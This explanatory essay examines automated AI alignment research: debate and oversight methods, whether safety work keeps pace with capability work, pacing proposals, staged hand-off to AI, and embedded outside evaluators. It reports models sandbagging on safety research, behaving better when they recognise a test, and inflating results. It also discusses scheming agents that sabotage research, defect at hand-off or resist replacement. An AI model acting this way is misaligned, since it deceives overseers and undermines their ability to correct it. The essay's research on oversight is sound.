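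Anthropic's success with "difficult advice" shows that training can carry over to quite different situations. But the team could measure the behaviour it wanted, so it could test datasets to see which worked. When a task is hard to supervise, developers can't see whether the training has worked, so they would need either a better way to evaluate the results or a theory that predicts how training generalises, which researchers don't yet have.

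Scalable oversight is meant to provide the second of these. Some methods improve human judgement. In the Delphi method, for example, experts give their opinions separately, then revise them after seeing a summary of what the others think. More ambitious methods split a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue about a claim, such as that an experiment shows that a model is honest. One sets out the steps of the argument, the other attacks the step it considers weakest, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle without evaluating the whole argument.

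Bowkis and colleagues note that when a debate splits a problem into smaller pieces, the last piece may still require hard judgement. For example, the debate might end on whether an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is relevant to a much more capable one, and experts could easily disagree about that. Splitting the problem is still worthwhile if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often this is true in alignment research.

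People also have to combine the separate pieces correctly. Debate is designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. A person could judge each of the ten papers correctly and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 17%. The experiments with AI critics support part of the hope for scalable oversight, because the critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But those flaws were in a single piece of work, where someone could point to them, while a flaw in how people combine a thousand results isn't in any one of the results.

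Another proposal, from Bowkis and colleagues, is to reduce the number of results that need to be combined. An agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results chosen to be as informative as possible. Developers would give these results to a second agent and score them by how well it could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then only have to check a few results carefully. This would be safer than letting an agent pick out the most important existing papers, which requires trusting its opinion of what is important.

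However, the proposed score rewards a condensed version for reproducing the original research's conclusions, including any that are false. If ten papers wrongly conclude that a model is safe, a perfect condensed version would lead to the same conclusion. The benefit would have to come from the human check, since a reviewer is more likely to notice the assumption beneath three results than beneath three thousand. Bowkis and colleagues offer the idea only as a direction for future research.

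To find out which of these methods work, researchers need hard judgements with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only specialists can answer. If non-specialists who use an oversight method reach the specialists' conclusions, the method has improved their judgement. Researchers could also use finished projects that an agent hasn't seen, much as in the shadow evaluations, and test whether it draws the conclusions that later proved correct. A method that fails such tests is probably not ready for safety assessments. Even a method that passes would be unproven for models more capable than any specialist, because nobody could supply the answers.

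## Will automation speed up safety work as much as capability work?

Even correct automated alignment research could arrive too late. The agents that run alignment experiments can also run capability experiments, so a company that uses them for both may improve its models faster than it learns to align them.

Leike saw this risk when he first proposed the idea in March 2022. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, he called it plausible that a system very similar to the one he proposed would speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. He wrote that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as ordinary machine learning researchers, and that machine learning research might already be getting automated by the time AI contributed much to alignment. This is roughly what happened at Anthropic, where Claude was writing almost all of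 the research code months before the company published its first results from automated alignment researchers.

### What unequal shares would do

In the bottleneck formula, the overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI takes over and how much faster AI does it. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and takes over 90% of capability work but only 60% of alignment work. Capability research then becomes 5.3 times as fast, and alignment research 2.2 times as fast. Nobody has measured these shares, so the table shows how the speedups change as the shares vary.

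| Capability work automated | Alignment work automated | Speed of AI compared with people | Capability speedup | Alignment speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 10 times | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 60% | 100 times | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 times | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 60% | 10 times | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 times | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Suppose that before automation it took a year to build a new generation of models and a year to work out how to align it. In the top row's case, automation would have the models ready after 2.3 months and the alignment work after 5.5. The company would then have to wait more than three months or go ahead without the alignment work.

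Making the agents another ten times faster widens the gap between capability and alignment work, because people still do 40% of the alignment work at their old speed. Alignment work speeds up much more if AI does 80% of it instead of 60%.

The gap nearly closes if AI takes over only 70% of capability work, which could happen if capability researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. Alignment researchers may have to wait less. In Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers, most training runs took between half an hour and two hours on small models. But researchers then have to test whether the results hold for large models, which takes as many chips as capability research does.

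Leike told AXRP in 2023 that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, far above any of these shares, to get 100 or 1,000 times as much research output. The formula gives the same figures if AI does its part instantly. If AI did 60% of the tasks, output could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level.

### Why capability might pull ahead

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects the shares to be unequal because capability researchers have better scores to work with. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software, the best model scored around 20% when the test came out in 2024. By early 2026, several models scored above 85%. Lermen adds that a model can't fake high performance. This claim is slightly too strong, since the agents in Epoch's experiment inflated their results with repeated runs, but people who use a weak model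 soon notice that it is weak.

A model can appear aligned when it isn't, for instance by behaving better when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29%. When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

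Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions that capability researchers can ignore, such as how a system should behave when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. They also need a reliable AI overseer, because people can't read everything so many agents write, and building one is itself an alignment problem. By Lermen's estimate, 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time readers could read.

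Lermen thinks that capability research will also speed itself up, because better agents do better research on agents. This is like moving from the first row of the table to the second, where capability research goes from 5.3 to 9.2 times its old speed and alignment research hardly changes.

A delay of a few months in safety research would matter little in most fields. Today a company that finds a misaligned model can go back to an earlier one, retrain it or pause, but Lermen fears that a strongly superhuman model could hide its aims, resist correction and prevent its own replacement. He calls this an "unrecoverable alignment failure", which no later discovery would help fix.

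The experiments from 2026 support only part of this argument. Agents made quick progress on alignment failures that had benchmarks, and they did badly at open-ended research whether or not it concerned alignment. Progress seems to depend on whether researchers can measure success. Lermen is right if a larger share of alignment research than of capability research lacks a good measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues also believe this, but nobody has compared the two shares.

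Even some measurable failures will be slow to study because, as Chen and colleagues warn, they may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. Researchers trying to improve models at long tasks face the same wait, but they can release a model that sometimes fails at such tasks. Releasing one that sometimes becomes dangerous during them would be much worse.

### Can the two be separated?

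Pachocki describes OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought until there were models that reason in words. He also considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If capability research regularly produces new alignment methods, comparing the speeds of safety and capability work exaggerates the risk that safety will fall behind.

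But safety work can also speed up capability work, and capability work can undermine safety methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to direct and also much more useful, which brought in money for further scaling. Advances in pretraining are now weakening chain-of-thought monitoring, which advances in reasoning had made possible. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment that generalises may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

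Because companies will automate experiments anyway, Cotton-Barratt would rather work on what those experiments will lack, including better measures and AI that is good at conceptual research. He suggests collecting training data for such AI, building benchmarks, and finding ways to learn more from existing conceptual research. He calls this "somewhat fraught" because it could also feed into dangerous technologies, but he thinks it is probably worth doing. In terms of the formula, he wants to raise the share of alignment work that AI can take over.

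Cotton-Barratt also describes a kind of direct alignment work that might keep pace with capability. A model that is already fairly well aligned, and wants to become more so, would think about each change to itself instead of being adjusted blindly towards a training objective. A more intelligent model could do this better. But this works only if the model really cares about being aligned at the start, and he admits that it would be hard to be confident of that. If people were wrong, they would have given a misaligned model influence over its own training.

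### A benchmark for safety research

Another way to narrow the gap is to give alignment researchers more scores like those capability researchers have. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposed a large benchmark of how well AI does safety research. The benchmark, which nobody has built yet, would consist of tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as finding a model's hidden goal or making a model harder to jailbreak. AuditBench and a few other benchmarks already cover parts of the field, and at least two small companies specialise in creating such tasks, but no benchmark covers all of it.

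Researchers would learn from the benchmark which tasks they can delegate and to which model. frmsaul also hopes that a public ranking would lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compete to have the best safety research assistant, as they already compete on coding.

A model might sandbag on safety research, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it could. frmsaul reports that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this. Such a model would slow alignment research without slowing capability research, so the gap between them would widen even if the model were equally able at both. Researchers might detect sandbagging by looking for models that score much lower on safety research than on similar capability tasks. A low score could also mean that the model is bad at safety research, so they would still have to investigate.

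People would still have to choose which metrics are worth improving, as frmsaul accepts. Some questions are also hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety method will keep working on more intelligent models. If such work makes up 40% of alignment research, using benchmarks to automate the other 60% can't make the research as a whole more than 2.5 times faster, though it could free up researchers' time for the remaining 40%.

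Training AI to do well on the benchmark could also make it better at capability research. frmsaul isn't very worried, because companies already spend so much on capability that the extra effect would be small. This seems right, but improving both fields at once would limit how far the benchmark could close the gap between them. If Cotton-Barratt is correct that experiments in both fields need largely the same skills, an agent that learns to run better alignment experiments will run better capability experiments too.

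### Who gets the agents?

Agents speed up alignment research only if a company assigns them to it. The best available figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since agents also do safety work.

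The 6% covers one week at one company, and it may understate the safety effort because safety researchers often study small models, and reading transcripts or designing tests needs few chips. It also depends on how the company classifies work that serves both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track how companies allocate computing power, how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee it. Regular figures from several companies would show whether safety's share rises as agents improve.

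Doubling safety research's share of a company's chips would take little away from capability research. If the share rose from 6% to 12%, everything else would fall from 94% to 88%, a loss of about one sixteenth. Safety research would not necessarily go twice as fast, because something other than chips may be its main constraint, but a company could hardly argue that the loss to its other work is too large to justify trying.

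Sceptics doubt that companies will choose to put most of their human-level AI to work on alignment. They already employ many people who could do alignment research, and assign most of them to capability work. If the plan makes sense for AI, it is hard to see why it doesn't make sense for people now. The first company to build such an AI will probably have a rival only a few months behind it, so it will have the same reason as today to put capability first. Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI didn't keep its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team.

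Companies could reply that the balance between safety and capability work should change as models become more dangerous, and that today's models don't yet justify a change. This is a reasonable policy if they follow it. But they would have to shift toward safety work just when the agents had become most valuable for capability research.

A small share of the labour might also be enough. If safety gets 5% both before and after automation, the number of agents working on it will grow at the same rate as the number working on capability. Success then depends on whether alignment gets harder faster than the agents get better at it. More labour should improve the odds of success either way, though not by much if alignment work is held back by a lack of human judgement.

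### Slowing capability down

The other way to narrow the gap is to slow capability research, which people in the field call pacing. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but they want the option because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

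Pachocki went further in September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that month for slowing the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier AI development more broadly.

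Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei recommends a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than Amodei's recommendation, but he says the company may lengthen it.

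Anthropic's promise to wait two weeks before using a new model covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its alignment researchers can apparently use the model at once. The wait would give them better agents than their colleagues in capability research for those two weeks, as well as affecting how fast capability advances. But if an experiment could serve either purpose, someone has to decide whether the wait applies, and the company has an interest in that decision.

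Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, it allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

IFP, a US think tank, connects pacing and allocation more explicitly. It proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to safety research, to making society more resilient, or to helping people use existing AI, so that they would not sit idle.

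### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Amodei's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks.

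The waiting period has a larger effect. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

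Waiting before using each new model causes only a short delay because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations, they lose 120 days. If each model made research four times as fast, they would lose 45 days per generation. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when new models are much better than old ones, which is also when extra time to study them would be most valuable.

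All these estimates depend on one forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be true, since six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead and still give alignment researchers less than a week before dangerous capabilities arrive.

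### Too slow or not slow enough

Many of Amodei's critics want him to slow down far more. In September he hoped pacing might buy a year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would not buy that much time. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, and thinks it will take many years of slower progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

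Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. It could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and it would delay benefits such as new medicines. He believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument about rivals also applies, more weakly, to the slowdown Amodei does want. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland replies that the lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world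 should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. How much that slowed the field would depend on whether other companies also stopped.

Pachocki sees defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because other people's AI will get better at breaking into computer systems and defenders will need capable, aligned AI to secure them. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The need for defence is a better argument for using new models to fix software than for using them immediately to build their successors, and developers could still use them to fix software during a waiting period.

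Others question the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June, Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown only days after it had reportedly filed for its stock market listing. The timing is a good reason not to leave enforcement to the company, but it has little bearing on whether a slowdown would help alignment.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but expects the government's judgements to be contested because nobody can yet assess such risks well. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but a cap would also hold back safety research unless the rules exempted it. An exemption would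 give companies a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

Finally, a slowdown might also hold back alignment, if Pachocki is right that a theory of generalisation is unlikely to come soon without more powerful AI. But extra time helps most with the work that AI can't yet do. In the example with a year of alignment work, AI finishes its 60% in about three weeks, and people need almost five months for the rest.

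## What would a realistic path to AI-assisted alignment research involve?

On a realistic path, agents would start with research that people can check and take on harder work as evidence of their reliability grew. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for such a path in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people have "a real shot" at it but spends most of the essay on how it could fail.

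Carlsmith's target is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after Leike's 2022 proposal. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people who couldn't align a superintelligence without AI help might still be able to build an alignment MVP and use it to help align more capable systems. Carlsmith admits that the target is somewhat imprecise, because experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

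People could supervise such an AI by reading its research as it appeared and stepping in only when they saw a problem. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the later point at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can evaluate research by examining the output or the process that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by following its arguments, while most other people have to rely on the authors' reputations and peer review. Many judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because the details fit together and partly because few people could invent such a consistent story. A superintelligent suspect could easily invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

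The same applies to a manager whose code reviews catch innocent mistakes but not bugs a programmer has hidden on purpose. Her reviews are good enough if she has reason to believe the programmer isn't hiding anything. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust their human colleagues, but with an AI they have to find those reasons by studying its behavior or internal activity.

Carlsmith suggests testing how far an AI's good behaviour carries over to harder tasks. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it will behave on level 3. This fails if the AI is scheming, because it may do honest work wherever it expects a check. A schemer could also sabotage its research or withhold its best work, so Carlsmith thinks people would need much stronger evaluation if they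 couldn't rule out scheming.

### Does measurable success earn trust?

Carlsmith would automate empirical and formal research first, because people are fairly good at judging it. Experiments expose false hypotheses, and mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. Answers to conceptual questions are harder to judge because people can only evaluate them by thinking about them, as in philosophy or forecasting, where experts have agreed less often. Agents could do a huge amount of empirical work on oversight, generalisation and detecting scheming. People could then use the results to automate conceptual work more safely.

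He is somewhat reassured that companies also need to evaluate fuzzy work in biology or business, so they have commercial reasons to learn how. But they might learn too late, or only with models that are already dangerous. A mistake would also do more harm in alignment, where there may be no second chance.

Success on measurable work does not by itself show that an agent can do research that is hard to measure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did well on measurable alignment failures but badly in the shadow evaluations, so their leaderboard results were a poor guide to their research judgement.

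A test is good evidence of judgement only if an agent with poor judgement would probably fail it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has good judgement, and that an agent with good judgement would certainly pass. A pass raises the company's confidence to only 53% if an agent with poor judgement would pass 90% of the time, but to 83% if such an agent would pass 20% of the time. Benchmarks on which agents can raise their scores by trying 150 methods are closer to the 90% case. Unpublished research projects, where an agent has to choose the approach and specialists already know a lot about the answer, are closer to the 20% case.

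Carlsmith's plan doesn't depend only on agents earning trust in this way, because people would also learn from the agents' experiments which oversight methods work. Agents could run the tests of debate and similar methods that Bowkis and colleagues propose, and people could use the results without trusting the agents' judgement. This seems the stronger half of his argument, but it still leaves a gap between the hardest questions with known answers and questions without known answers. The physics example works only if level 3 is hard in the same way as level 2, and deciding what a superintelligence should aim for is a different kind of problem from reducing a deception score.

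### Five stages

The table divides the path into five stages. Its conditions are based on one reasonable reading of the 2026 experiments, and laboratories have not agreed on them.

| What agents do | What people still do | What should allow the next stage | What should halt progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run experiments that people specify | Choose the question and design; check a sample of runs | Independent reruns match the agents' results, and logs match their reports | Agents hide reruns or failures, or change a test |
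| Search for methods that raise scores on human-made measures | Build the measures, keep tests hidden, decide which methods to use | Gains hold on hidden tests and other models, over many projects | Open scores rise but hidden scores don't |
| Propose measures | Decide which properties matter and whether a measure captures them | The measures expose flaws that a separate team planted, and predict failures in later use | Models improve on the agents' measures but not on human ones |
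| Assemble safety assessments | Check the main assumptions; decide on release | Assessments of past models prove well calibrated, and agents find errors planted in the evidence | Conclusions barely change when someone removes important evidence |
| Direct the research | Set goals and limits; keep the power to stop | There is no later stage | Signs of scheming, or loss of the means to detect it |

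Labs already routinely use agents to run specified experiments, and in Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers, agents searched for methods. Labs have also begun to let agents design tests, so they may not go through the stages in order. A lab could also be at different stages in different subjects. For example, it might reasonably let agents propose measures of code quality years before it lets them propose measures of honesty.

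People would halt the kind of work that went wrong and go back to the last arrangement that had worked. For example, an agent that hid reruns could still run experiments if software automatically recorded and reported every run. Evidence of scheming is different, because it would cast doubt on everything the model had done.

### One project through the first two stages

Suppose a lab discovers that its model repeats a data analysis until one attempt works, then describes only that attempt. The lab's researchers want the model to report the failed attempts too, so they write 500 tasks on which early attempts usually fail and count how often the model's final report mentions the failures. Scoring looks easy because the computer logs every attempt.

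For the first experiment, a researcher asks an agent to train the model on 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples of honest reports, with four random seeds for each amount, making 12 runs. The agent writes and runs the code, then concludes that the best amount raises the share of honest reports from 38% to 57%. The researcher reads 50 reports and finds that the agent's script counts any report containing the word "failed" as honest, including "none of the checks failed". With a corrected script, the share still rises, but from 30% to 45%. Only someone who read the reports could have found the error. The share typically varies by about four percentage points between seeds.

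The team now asks five agents to find a better method. Before the agents start, people write four more tests and store them where the agents can't read them. One uses chemistry data. Another contains only tasks where nothing goes wrong, to catch a model that has learned to confess to failures that never happened. In the third, the model works for two days and reports to another AI instead of a person. The team keeps the fourth sealed for later.

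People also write down in advance what would count as success. The gains on the chemistry tasks and the two-day tasks must each be at least half the gain on the open test. The model may invent failures in at most 5% of reports, and its programming score may fall by at most two points. Checking the last condition takes about 3,000 programming questions if the model answers roughly 80% correctly. With 300 questions, chance alone could easily move the result by six points.

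Before training anything, each agent has to describe its method, explain why it should work and state which result would count against it. The system then freezes the text, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. After about 150 attempts, the best method scores 88% on the open test. Part of that score is probably luck, because even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about ten points above the average. The team therefore retrains the model with new seeds, and the method averages 80%. This is 50 points above the original model, so the method has to gain at least half as much, 25 points, on both the chemistry tasks and the two-day tasks.

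Honest reports rise from 28% to 66% on chemistry. The model invents failures in 3% of reports, and its programming score falls by one point. But honest reports rise only from 25% to 33% on the two-day tasks. The team repeats the training on a model from another developer and finds the same pattern, so neither result seems specific to one model. The agent had written that its method would work on tasks of any length, so its explanation was evidently wrong or incomplete, even though the method is useful.

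The head of the team adopts the method for short tasks. On long tasks, she has software check every report against the logs, and she rules that nobody may cite the result as evidence that the model is honest in long projects. She does not let the agents try again on the same two-day test. If they submitted 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The agents may keep working on the problem, but the team will judge their next method on the sealed test.

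This project would count in favour of letting these agents take on more, since they found a useful method and did not cheat. Justifying the next stage would take many such projects, preferably including some in which the agents' written predictions came true.

### When agents choose the measures

If an agent had designed this project's tests, it might never have thought of the two-day tasks, and nobody would have discovered the method's main weakness. Li and colleagues found that people still contribute most when formulating the problem, so this is the stage to automate most cautiously.

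A laboratory could test an agent's measures on models with planted flaws, like those in AuditBench. The agent's measure of honesty adds to the existing human measures if it separates the dishonest models from the others and catches some that those measures miss. The laboratory could also track whether models that do badly on a new measure in January cause more trouble for users by June. Testing on planted flaws is quick but covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant. Tracking models in use covers real failures, but it's slow and can't safely include the worst ones.

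Safety assessments are harder to test because experts have no agreed way to make them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. An agent can't learn to reproduce a good method that people don't have, though it might help them develop one.

For practice, a laboratory could give an agent everything known about an old model before its release and ask the agent for predictions. Ten old models would be too few to check the calibration of the agent's overall assessments. But each assessment rests on smaller claims, such as how often the model cheats on programming tasks in its first month of use, and 200 such predictions would be enough for a useful check. The agent's training data must not include information about those models, which would rule out most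 well-known models.

People could also tamper with the evidence, by slipping in a seriously flawed study or removing the three most important results, and see whether the agent's conclusion changed. If it hardly changed, the agent would probably be arguing for a conclusion it already had.

### Handing over direction

In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer (2025) offers a test for the last step, letting an AI complete a task by itself, such as building a more capable successor. Clymer argues that this is safer than continuing to rely on human oversight if the AI is essentially at least as capable of the task as the people it replaces and at least as trustworthy in pursuing it.

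This standard is sensible because it doesn't require an AI to be perfect when people aren't. But an AI could meet it because human oversight had got worse. Suppose research moves so fast that human overseers would have a 30% chance of missing a fatal mistake, and the AI 20%. The AI would be the safer choice, but the danger would still be enormous. Slowing the research might be safer than either option, so a company should compare the AI with the best oversight people could provide if they had more time.

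It would also be hard to establish that the AI is trustworthy, because no earlier task is quite like creating its own successor. An AI might do six-month projects faithfully and plan to defect only when people let it do so. One reply beneath Clymer's post is that people might be able to detect the AI thinking about such a plan. That was more reassuring in early 2025 than it is now, because models have become better at reasoning without writing down their thoughts.

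*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets a more demanding standard. It describes full deference as letting AI do nearly all the work of building its successors, manage outside dangers and make strategic decisions. For this, the AI must not be scheming, and it must also do good work on messy problems whose answers nobody can check and show sound judgement where it gets little or no feedback.

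Redwood recommends deferring to the least capable AI that can do the job, probably one no cleverer than the best human experts, because more capable systems are harder to align and more likely to scheme. Even at that level, the AI might work more than 30 times as fast as a person. Carlsmith sets nearly the same capability target but doesn't require people to stop supervising the AI once it gets there.

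The first AI need not be perfectly aligned or wise, as long as it can make its successors more aligned and wiser. Redwood calls this range of starting points the "basin of good deference". It estimates that with a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, the AIs would have perhaps a greater than 90% chance of managing the risks. But most of the difficulty lies in getting that good start, and Redwood acknowledges that nobody knows how large the basin is. It also considers a rushed handover hugely risky and thinks buying more time would be much better.

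People can hand over research decisions to AI gradually. If an AI were reliable at planning experiments but poor at strategy, people could let it plan experiments and keep the strategic decisions until a later model was good enough. For each kind of decision, they would need to know whether they could still notice and reverse a serious mistake. An AI's allocation of next week's chips is easy to reverse, but its choice of values for its successor may not be.

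### Who checks the laboratory?

A company that decides for itself whether its agents are ready for the next stage has a strong incentive to say yes. Outsiders could check, but they would need to see the agents' logs, the failed tests and the unreleased models that do much of the research. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic, 2026) reports that Anthropic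 can't veto their conclusions.

The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This threshold is similar to the conditions in the table, and outsiders were able to disagree in public about whether the models had crossed it.

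Readers still can't judge much of the evidence for themselves. Anthropic said it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on withheld evidence. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Publishing only the conclusions is therefore a loss, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

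OpenAI started with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

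Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. This is one of the most important things to know before letting a model work on the next one. Apollo will publish two reports. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

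Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models and read their raw chains of thought to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them.

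In automated research, a lab's newest agents may work on their successors for months before the lab releases those agents, if it ever does. Evaluators who could publish only on released models would be unable to report on the systems whose work most needed checking.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary work with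 credible partners but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. Both points seem fair, and it is useful that Apollo could complain publicly.

Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, since companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Setting pass marks before an experiment would help. In the invented project, an evaluator who knew nothing about honesty research could have confirmed that the method needed to gain 25 points on two-day tasks and gained only 8. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the tests were good, which takes expertise and access to what the company chose not to test.

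### Irving's backup plan

Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks it would be better not to build superintelligence yet and to keep automated alignment as a backup. In 2026 he helped found Resolution, a non-profit, to work on the backup. It was called Sequent for its first two weeks (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

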